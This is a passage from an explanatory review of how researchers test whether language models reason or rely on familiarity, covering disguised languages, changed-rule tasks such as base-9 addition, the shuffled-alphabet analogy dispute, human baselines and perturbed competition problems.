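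The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the disguised ones. Some of the largest drops were in widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 points on an Italian one. Among the harder problems, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers, as we would expect if models had been using their knowledge of the language.

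The researchers also tested this more directly by removing the example sentences needed to solve the questions. On questions that are hard to guess, GPT-4o still answered 7% correctly in the original spelling, but only 1% in the disguised spelling. So it could answer some questions without solving them, and disguising the spelling removed most of that ability.

Contamination cannot explain the whole drop. Four models attempted five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, and all four did worse on the disguised versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 25% to 15%. Five problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they show that a model can benefit from knowing a language even when it has never seen the problem.

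These scores come from models of 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no rerun on models from late 2026. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence. Members of the International Linguistics Olympiad's jury marked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to that year's new problems and gave it a score worth a gold medal. The researchers found that models may know something about some of the languages, but that this didn't help significantly. The languages were rare, such as Iquito and Komnzo, so the result doesn't rule out large losses on disguised Japanese or Finnish.

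### Are meaningful names fair help?

One objection to all these tests is that names are legitimate information. Anyone who reads "pick up" in instructions uses the meaning of the words, and nobody would normally call that action "attack". A model that plans well only with sensible names may still be useful.

Whether a drop in performance after renaming counts against a model's competence depends on what the names contribute. In a formal planning task, the rules fully specify what each action does, so the planner Scorpion Maidu solves the same tasks with any names. A model that needs familiar names for such a task has not mastered the whole procedure. In the problem about cows and hens, the names supply facts that the problem doesn't state, such as how many legs each animal has, so a model that fails without them may still be able to add up legs. MemoReason replaces a city with an invented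 one, which removes only what the model knows about that particular city and keeps the information that it is a city.

The second objection is that, as with chess notation, a model may simply misread invented strings because they split into odd tokens.

Several results suggest that this is not the main explanation. The names in Mystery Blocksworld are mostly ordinary English words, but accuracy still fell sharply. One of the 15 sets used random strings, and QwQ-32B needed only about 2,000 reasoning tokens with it because it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. In MemoReason, changing only the numbers and dates, not names, lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 4.5 points on questions whose answers stayed the same.

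Khouja and colleagues tested the objection with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model. They either put a dash between every two letters of the unknown language or made each letter a separate token.

| Version | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Disguised spelling | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Separating the letters did not help with the disguised problems, which the researchers take as evidence that tokens alone do not explain the drop. But the gap between the original and disguised spellings also shrank, from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single letters. This could happen if familiar tokens had been helping with the original spelling, or if separating the letters kept the model from recognising words it knew. The scores are too close to zero to distinguish these explanations.

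Testing people gives a better idea of how much harder the spelling itself makes a problem, because people do not read in tokens. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 English speakers who knew no other language to original or disguised versions of six easy problems. Those with the disguised versions scored almost 6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .059). None of the participants could have known the languages, so if the difference is real, it probably came from the strange look of the words. The reasoning models also lost about 6 points on these problems, so that loss is not evidence that their scores depended on familiarity with the languages. The other models lost more. Nobody has made this comparison on the harder problems, which make up most of the benchmark.

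## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A counterfactual task keeps a problem's ordinary content but changes one rule, such as the number base in addition. Using invented names leaves the rules unchanged.

Wu and colleagues built the best-known tests of this kind in 2023. They changed the conditions of 11 tasks but kept the same type of input. For each task they also wrote a *comprehension check*, an easy question that tests whether the model has understood the changed conditions.

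### Adding in base 9

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 10 comes straight after 8 and stands for nine. To add 27 and 62:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, which is 10 in base 9. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write down the carried 1. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms that 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9 and is therefore written as 100 in base 9.

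Wrong answers can also be informative here. A model that repeats the familiar base-10 sum outputs 89, which is not a valid number in base 9 because it contains the digit 9. A model that adds in base 10 and then converts the total to base 9 outputs 108.

Some sums are useless for this test because their answer is the same in both bases. For example, 12 + 13 is 25 in both, so a model that ignores the new rule still gets it right. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose answer changes. The same precaution made a large difference in their programming test, which used a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On all 164 problems, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 68%. On the 53 problems where the numbering affects the result, it fell from 83% to 41%, a drop more than twice as large.

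### Checking that the model understood the rule

In the check for base 9, the model must name the number that follows a given one. For example, 30 follows 28, and 31 follows 30. Half of the 200 questions require a carry, as the first example does, and the other half test whether the model carries when it shouldn't. The questions without a carry have the same answers in base 10, so a model that ignores the new rule still scores 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 77%. If it answered all the questions without a carry correctly, it got only 54% of the others right.

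GPT-4 scored 90% on this check. Even if all its mistakes were on questions with a carry, it got 80% of those right. At that rate, it should get two such steps right in a row about 64% of the time, but it solved only 39% of the sums. It seems to have interpreted "base 9" correctly but failed at adding in it.

The table shows the scores of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) on all 11 tasks. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, except when the model had to write programs.

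| Task | Changed rule | Comprehension check | Default | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | Give the next number | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output | Lists start at 1 | Pick out one letter of a word | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Write a program | Lists start at 1 | None of its own | 83% | 41% | – |
| Find the subject and verb | Different word order | Restore a three-word sentence | 76% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
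| Draw a logical conclusion | False premises | Say which premise holds | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Locate objects in a room | Compass directions moved | State the new directions | 98% | 9–71% | 100% |
| Draw an object with code | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top | 86% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Finger a guitar chord | Strings retuned | Name notes on each string | 43% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Name a note in a famous tune | Different key | Name a note of the scale | 64% | 45% | 94% |
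| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where they start | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | Judge a finished set | 100% | 61% | 96% |

In the chess test, every opening was legal from one starting position and illegal from the other. If GPT-4 had kept using the normal position, it would have scored about 12%. It scored 54%, which is close to chance. It wasn't simply reciting the old rules, but it could not work out what followed from the new position, even though it could say where the pieces now stood.

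In the logic task, the drop from 99% to 83% partly reflects how the researchers chose the problems. They picked 81 for which GPT-4 classified every premise as true and its judgment of whether the conclusion was true pointed to the right answer. These judgments therefore helped on all the default versions, but not after the premises were rewritten. The changed versions may also have been too easy, because if a rewrite only turns "dogs" into "headphones", a model can change the word back and solve the original.

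A good check of whether a model understands the new rule excludes lucky guesses. For word order, Wu and colleagues used sentences such as "anna john saw", in which either person could have seen the other. With "anna cake ate", a model could ignore the rule and still put the words in a sensible order. A check also has to be much easier than the task, which is not always possible. For example, picking a letter out of a word under the new numbering already requires running a little code, so a model that fails may understand the rule but be bad at running code.

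### Common and uncommon bases

The table shows that GPT-4 does better in base 16 than in bases 9 and 11. If changed rules were hard only because they differ from the default, we would expect the opposite. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to 10, while base 16 needs six extra digits, usually the letters A to F, and has many more single-digit sums to know.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
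|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, answer only | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Two digits, step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Two digits, after 16 worked examples | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Four digits, step by step | 24% | 15% | 83% | 9% | 9% |

Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are much more common in text than bases 9 and 11. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11 when they answered directly. This is strong evidence for an effect of familiarity, because difficulty alone would produce a different order. Similarly, the easiest change in the room task was usually swapping north and south, which matches the way some plotting software draws its axes. PaLM-2 did better with that swap than with the default.

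The third row shows that GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. A few examples cannot replace long exposure, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Wu and colleagues correctly stress that a gap remained, but the first two rows greatly understate what GPT-4 could do in base 9.

They also point out that accuracy falls more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers get longer, and take this as a sign of memorisation. Ordinary slips can explain part of the difference. A model that gets 39% of two-digit sums right, and is equally likely to slip in every column, should get about 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%, of four-digit sums right. GPT-4 scored exactly 15% in base 9. Slips don't fully explain the results in bases 11 and 16, where its accuracy fell much further than this calculation predicts.

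Models with higher default scores still tend to score higher under changed rules. In the logic task, GPT-4 came first on both versions, followed by PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 and Claude. We would expect this if part of the skill carries over, since a model has to combine premises whether or not they are true. But some of the agreement could come from more general abilities, such as following instructions, and four models would rank in the same order by chance one time in 24. The room task is an exception, as GPT-4 had the best default score but its score also dropped the most. Default scores therefore predict reasonably well which model will do better under a new rule, but they are poor predictors of how well it will do.

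### Later tests with changed rules

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding it for good answers, and it has greatly raised scores on mathematics benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used it to train two small Qwen2.5 models on competition problems. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 74.0% on the MATH benchmark whether it had trained on the usual training problems or on the test problems themselves.

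Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held. In one rewritten problem, the number of divisors of a number is the sum of certain values instead of their product. For 12 the values are 3 and 2, so the answer should be 5. The trained model found both values, multiplied them as usual and answered 6. Overall, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on rewritten ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

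Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite instead of reasoning. The divisor example fits that conclusion, but the size of the drop is less reliable. Three people audited 50 rewritten problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% to be solvable, so some of the problems may be flawed. Chen and colleagues did not report checking the reference answers, which also came from Gemini. Two of the published examples have problems. One redefines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer in kilometres per hour instead of hours per kilometre. Another puts subtraction before multiplication, so that 3*x* − 2 is supposed to mean 3 × (*x* − 2), but many people would treat 3*x* as a single quantity and subtract 2 from it.

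There was also no comprehension check, and the untrained models did not take the rewritten test. The result therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning made the models worse or better at following new rules, or had no effect.

A test with formal rules avoids most of these ambiguities. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs and a complete definition of what each symbol does. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that 7 + 2 is 5 and "less than" means "greater than". In another they replaced the symbols with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in text. The best models predicted the final values of up to 90% of programs under the normal rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs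 became more complex.

Because that range covers both changes, it does not show how much the new rules alone hurt performance. Comparing the two versions is still useful, because a swapped plus sign has an old meaning that can mislead a model and an unknown letter does not. A model that fails only with the swapped signs can probably follow the definitions but reverts to the signs' usual meanings. A model that fails with both may have trouble with the definitions, or with reading the letters, since the programs with unknown letters took about twice as many tokens.

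No one seems to have published a rerun of Wu and colleagues' 11 tasks on models from late 2026. Another changed-rule test, which started a long argument about what such tests measure, has been rerun recently.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems as well as university students or better. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training for it. One group of problems used strings of letters. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people say *i j k m*. There were six types of change:

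- **Extend:** *a b c d* becomes *a b c d e*.
- **Successor:** *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*.
- **Predecessor:** *b c d e* becomes *a c d e*.
- **Remove a repeat:** *a b b c d* becomes *a b c d*.
- **Fix:** *a b c w e* becomes *a b c d e*.
- **Sort:** *a d c b e* becomes *a b c d e*.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that such problems might have been in GPT-3's training data. They kept the six types but used a made-up alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a*, and they made the steps larger, so that *x y l k* becomes *x y l k b*, skipping *w*. The same change turns *t n j r* into *t n j r a*. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types. It did well only at removing repeats and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question. The 121 students given the same test did about as well as on the original problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell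 ran a similar test in early 2024, and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with altered alphabets.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also require counting. To see how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find their positions in a list, and language models were known to count badly. They gave GPT-4 the problems again and let it write and run code. It used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

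Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, disagreed that these problems require counting. Suppose *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, and the question is what *p d i c* becomes. GPT-4's code would find that *t* and *n* are letters 9 and 10 of the problem's alphabet and *c* is letter 24, then look up letter 25. But anyone can see that *n* follows *t*, find *c* and read off the next letter, *s*, without counting.

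Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks support their argument. When asked for the next letter in an altered alphabet, GPT-4 was right every time, and when asked for the previous letter, it was right at least 97% of the time. Difficulty with counting might still explain errors on Hodel and West's problems, which require skipping a letter, but it is a weak explanation for errors on the simplest problems in Lewis and Mitchell's test, which move by one letter.

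That test compared people with GPT models on several kinds of changed problem. These included letter strings and *digit matrices*, which are grids of numbers with one missing, such as a grid with the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random place or replaced the digits with symbols. The letter-string column shows the average over normal, shuffled and symbol alphabets.

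| | Simple letter strings | Digit matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models beat people on the original matrices and kept their lead when symbols replaced the digits. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, although it correctly located the blank in nine out of nine trials. One likely reason is that a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the blank is elsewhere, the model has to use the text that follows it and then give the answer separately.

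People too did much worse on harder letter strings, which combined the altered alphabet with other changes such as reversing the order. With one such change added, people scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 27%. Altering the alphabet then made less difference to the models' scores, partly because those scores were already lower.

### What running code does and does not rescue

The result with code supports part of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's claim. GPT-4 looked up positions without being told to, worked out what had changed in the example and applied the same change to new letters. Its failure without code therefore wasn't good evidence that it could not recognize analogies.

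But the code may not have caused the difference. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code could also write out its reasoning, and usually did. They asked that version again whenever it gave no definite answer, and they scored its answers by hand. A better comparison would have included a third version, with written reasoning and no code. The claim that GPT-4 matched people also rests on only 60 problems for each step size, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

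Code also changes the problem by turning the letters into numbers. The model then has to work out what 21 22 23 24 becomes if 6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10. It no longer has to search a strange alphabet and can use the familiar order of the integers instead. GPT-4 with code therefore showed that it could translate an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one and solve that. Musicians use a similar skill when they recall a tune in its usual key and then move it to another. The skill is real, but it is not evidence that the model could reason directly in the new order.

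According to Lewis and Mitchell, code worked well for successors, predecessors, extensions and repeats, but less well for fixing and sorting. Webb and his colleagues did not test code on alphabets of symbols.

Newer models have made the old scores outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, published in November, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five models. Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

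| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's reply, people scored 51.5% with steps of two, and four of the five models scored higher than that. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with steps of one, ten points below its score at high effort. The paper mentions no code execution, so written reasoning was probably enough.

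These results are limited evidence about familiarity because Long and colleagues did not run the problems with the normal alphabet, so they could not measure how much accuracy any model lost. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which could have lost very little. GLM-5.3 may be sensitive to the strange alphabet or simply bad at these problems. All 1,200 problems also use the alphabet that Hodel and West made up. Several papers have since printed it, and the problems themselves are online, so a model from 2026 may have trained on them. A tester can easily avoid this by shuffling the alphabet again. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) used several alphabets shuffled to different degrees and found that Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate as the order moved further from normal.

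### Finding side demands

The argument about counting concerns a side demand. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they forget part of the question. The paper distinguishes side demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but are still part of arithmetic, while putting the same sums into pictures or stories adds a side demand. Removing that demand makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic, though not necessarily an easier one, since a familiar story can also help.

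Their grammar experiment was one of several that compared ways of asking the same question. Another compared asking a model to produce the answer with checking whether it gave the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Models generally did worse in the more demanding version, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters or less training. A test with heavy side demands can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. The probability method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

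Changed rules nearly always add side demands, because the model has to read the new rule and keep it in mind. The shuffled alphabets suggest a way to find them:

1. **Write down every step of a solution, for both versions.** With the normal alphabet, a solver knows that *m* follows *l*. With a shuffled one, the solver has to search a printed list. The search is extra.
2. **Test the extra step alone.** Asking for the next letter does this. GPT-4's perfect score makes it unlikely that searching for one letter was the obstacle.
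3. **Add the step to the default version.** Lewis and Mitchell printed the alphabet in the prompt even when it was the normal one, so both versions had the same form. Hodel and West tried the larger steps with the normal alphabet, and GPT-3 got worse at five of the six types. Some of its trouble therefore had nothing to do with shuffling.
4. **Take the step away from both versions.** A tester could print each letter's neighbours next to it, which makes searching unnecessary without turning letters into numbers. If the gap between the normal and shuffled alphabets closes, the search caused it. If both scores rise and the gap stays, something else did.

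Nobody in the dispute seems to have tried the fourth step, which would have answered the question about counting more directly than code did.

Some extra demands are part of the ability being tested. Competence at addition includes being able to apply the procedure in any base, and so to set aside sums learned in base 10 when working in base 9. Some people might call this a side demand, but a model that can add in base 9 only when there are no cues for base 10 has limited competence at addition.

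Scoring can also introduce a side demand, because the solver has to guess which rule the tester had in mind. Suppose *f g h i* becomes *f g h j*. A solver who turns *e f g h* into *e f g j* follows a sensible rule, "replace the last letter with *j*", but gets no credit. In Lewis and Mitchell's first test, 39% of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule of this kind, and Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers did. This may matter in the recent rerun, where Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to fix a sequence with steps of two. Counting valid alternatives separately would show whether it was confused or was consistently using another rule.

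### Comparing models with people

Giving both versions to people who can do the original helps to show whether the changed one is simply harder. The three groups who tested people on letter strings did so under quite different conditions:

| | Webb, Holyoak and Lu | Hodel and West | Lewis and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 online | 121 students | 263 online |
| Letter problems per person | 6 | 18 | 14 |
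| Time | At most 10 minutes | Not stated | About 20–30 minutes |
| Example in the instructions | Normal alphabet | Also one with the new alphabet | One, with its solution |
| Reward | $3 | Course credit | $7, withheld for inattention |

Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that people did much worse with steps of two than with steps of one, but Hodel and West's students did about as well with large steps and a new alphabet as on the original problems. The students had an example that introduced the new alphabet, and each of them worked on both original and changed problems, so they had more practice. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's participants each saw only one step size. They scored 51.5% with little preparation, on a short, modestly paid task. With better instructions they would have scored higher, and GPT-4 with code might then have fallen short of human level.

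People and models should get the same information, even if the wording of their instructions differs. If people get a worked example with the new alphabet, the model should get one too. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt close to the instructions they gave people, but used a different one because all three models did better with it. This favored the models, since nobody tried several sets of instructions on people and kept the best.

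Equal time is harder to arrange, because a minute means something different for a person and a computer. In the early comparisons, people had a minute or two for each letter problem, while most of the GPT models had to answer at once. Wu and colleagues suspected that people might also do worse under a new rule when short of time, but would recover if they could think and revise. They did not test people, so this is still a guess for base 9 and most of their other tasks. A fair comparison would let people use pencil and paper and let the model write out its reasoning, with both limits set high enough that raising them would not change the results. If the model can run code, people should have at least a numbered copy of the alphabet.

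People and language models should be scored by the same rules when they don't answer a question. Webb, Holyoak and Lu asked GPT-4 again when it declined to answer, but a person who left a question blank would presumably have been marked wrong.

On the digit matrices, people scored 6 points higher when the blank moved. The move evidently did not make the problems harder in general, so GPT-4's drop in score needs another explanation.

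A human baseline cannot show whether a model reasons. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, but nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason by analogy. They tested their students only to confirm that the changed problems were fair.

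## Making the familiar solution wrong

In a base-9 problem, the prompt states the unusual rule. A tester can also edit a familiar problem without pointing out the change, so that it looks the same but its usual solution fails or is no longer the best. Psychologists first tried this on people in the 1940s and found that many did not notice.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, participants can fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units. Participants solved five problems with this method and then faced two other kinds of problem.

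| Problem | Jars | Target | Practised method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | – |
| Both methods work | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Only the short method works | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 | 28 − 3 = 25 |

More than 80% of participants missed the short method when both methods worked. When only the short method worked, 64% failed to solve the problem, compared with only 5% of a group that had skipped the introductory problems.

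Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one. Everyone in the experiment could subtract 3 from 28, so the failures did not come from a lack of skill.

### Chess masters who miss a shorter win

Luchins's participants had practised their method for only a few minutes. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested chess players whose habits had formed over years. They showed 34 strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. They asked the players to find the shortest win and set no time limit.

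Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All six grandmasters found the three-move win, compared with half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters.

The researchers then moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate and left the three-move win intact. Every player who had missed the win now found it. This second board is the most important part of the design because it shows that the players knew enough to find the win and that the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it.

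Bilalić and his colleagues also gave the second board to weaker players to measure the size of the effect. In a second experiment, they used four more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. The table pairs each strong group with a group about three standard deviations below it in skill.

| Experiment | Strong players, both solutions on the board | Found the better one | Weaker players, only the better one on the board | Found it |
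|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| First | Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| First | Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |
| Second | International masters and grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Second | Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Second | Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

Three standard deviations are about 600 Elo points, and a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about 3%. A familiar solution therefore made strong players perform about as well as players they would almost always beat.

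Bilalić and his colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes players more flexible. The stronger players did miss the better move less often. But the handicap, measured in skill, was about the same for most groups, so the strongest players may just have had more skill to spare. The results from the six grandmasters don't settle this, because a 600-point handicap would put them at the level of a good Class A player, and most Class A players solved the second board.

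Players who missed the three-move win had searched for about as long as those who found it, typically between 7 and 10 seconds. Twelve other chess experts who saw both solutions predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. Testers should therefore not trust a feeling that an altered problem is too obvious to fool anyone.

A third experiment showed that a familiar objection can mislead players too. Twelve specialists in one opening knew that a standard plan fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. In the last position, the bishop was on that square, but another change made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters played the plan, and none of the seven other players did.

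### A procedure for language models

The same design works for language models, with two versions of one problem replacing the two boards. A well-known example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05.

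1. Choose a known problem and confirm that the model solves it.
2. Make the smallest edit that defeats the usual method.
3. Make a second edit of about the same size that changes the answer but leaves the usual method working. This is the control.
4. Work out what the usual method gives for each version, and drop any item where the defeating edit leaves that answer correct.
5. Sort the errors into those that repeat the old method and all others.

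| Version | Edit | Right answer | Usual method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Control | The total is $1.30 | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| Usual method defeated | The bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The third version only deletes "more than the ball", which makes the problem easier. If a model gets the first two versions right but answers 5 cents to the third, difficulty is a poor explanation for the error. But 10 cents is also the tempting wrong answer to the original, so a careless solver would get the third version right by accident. The tester should give credit for the third version only when the model also solves the original.

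A model can give the original answer to an altered problem without having memorized it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes altered linguistics-olympiad puzzles on which leading models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the changed text. Those answers could come from memory of the published solution or from general knowledge of the language, and the paper does not distinguish between them.

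### Competition problems with simple and hard edits

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, applied this kind of design to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, making as few edits as possible while changing the answer, and a second person checked every answer. The original method still solves the simple variant but not the hard one.

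In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three, picked at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which leaves 20 of the 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the new condition but treated it as "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12.

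The table shows six of the 18 models, all now old.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The strongest models scored almost as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so small edits and new answers alone had little effect on them. On the hard variants, o1-mini's score fell by 16 points. However, the annotators deliberately chose edits that require harder mathematics, such as raising the degree of a polynomial, and a model can fail such a problem without wrongly applying the original solution.

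Examining the errors helps to separate these causes. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard variant after solving the original or the simple one. They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorised methods or assumptions caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. For o1-mini, that is about 8 points, or half of the drop. With so few errors, though, o1-mini's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

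Checking only for the old answer would have missed many of these cases. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard variants matched the answer to the original problem. A model can apply the old method to the new numbers and get an answer that is neither the original nor the correct one, so a tester needs to read the model's working or calculate in advance what the old method would produce.

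Testing a model only once on each problem can also mislead. The familiar solution made an error on the seating problem more likely, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still solved it in 10 of 20 further attempts. Only three of its ten mistakes came from treating the problem as the original one.

Huang and colleagues also tried something close to Luchins's introductory problems by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Nearly every model did better on the simple variants. On the hard variants, the example helped the large commercial models with some problems and misled them on others, and most models gained less than 5%. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) also gave models worked examples, and treated Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o needing several steps even on simple problems as a sign of a mental set. This is weak evidence, because a model may need to write out steps to be accurate.

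### Reflection problems in 2024

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, reported much larger drops on problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They kept most of the wording but changed the principle behind each problem. In one version, infections that had doubled every day now rose by the same number every day. In another, people who had made products together now walked together, so the number of people no longer affected the result. In a third, two amounts that had added up became two distances that overlap.

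The scores are averages for five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

| Change | Original | Changed | Errors that kept the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate amounts to overlapping distances | 99.1% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Working together to walking together | 73.3% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Doubling to steady growth | 86.8% | 12.5% | 51.4% |

The team then repeated the tests with o1-preview. Changing the numbers in the doubling problems did not significantly affect its accuracy, but it solved only 10% of the problems whose principle had changed. On average, it treated the changed problem as the original in 82.5% of its errors, and these results are what we would expect if it applied a stored method.

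The human comparison is limited because five colleagues each answered a fifth of the problems, so only one person tried each problem. They did worse than before on overlapping distances and better on the other two kinds. Unclear wording may also explain why five models all scored close to zero on overlapping distances, and one person per problem is too few to rule that out. The results are best read as a record of how strongly familiar wording could mislead the models of 2024.

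### Models that memorise puzzles and also learn from them

The drops do not establish that models match patterns instead of reasoning, though Ma and colleagues took them as evidence of this. An experiment that controlled the training shows why. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

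Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would have to be true, and it would be false because Ann is a knave. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer reverses, so Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. A program can make changes like this and compute the new answer.

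Xie and colleagues measured memorisation by how many solved puzzles a model fails after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles it still solves after the change)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 36 of those 90 after the change. The share it still solves is 0.4, so the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, which is the fraction of all 100 puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

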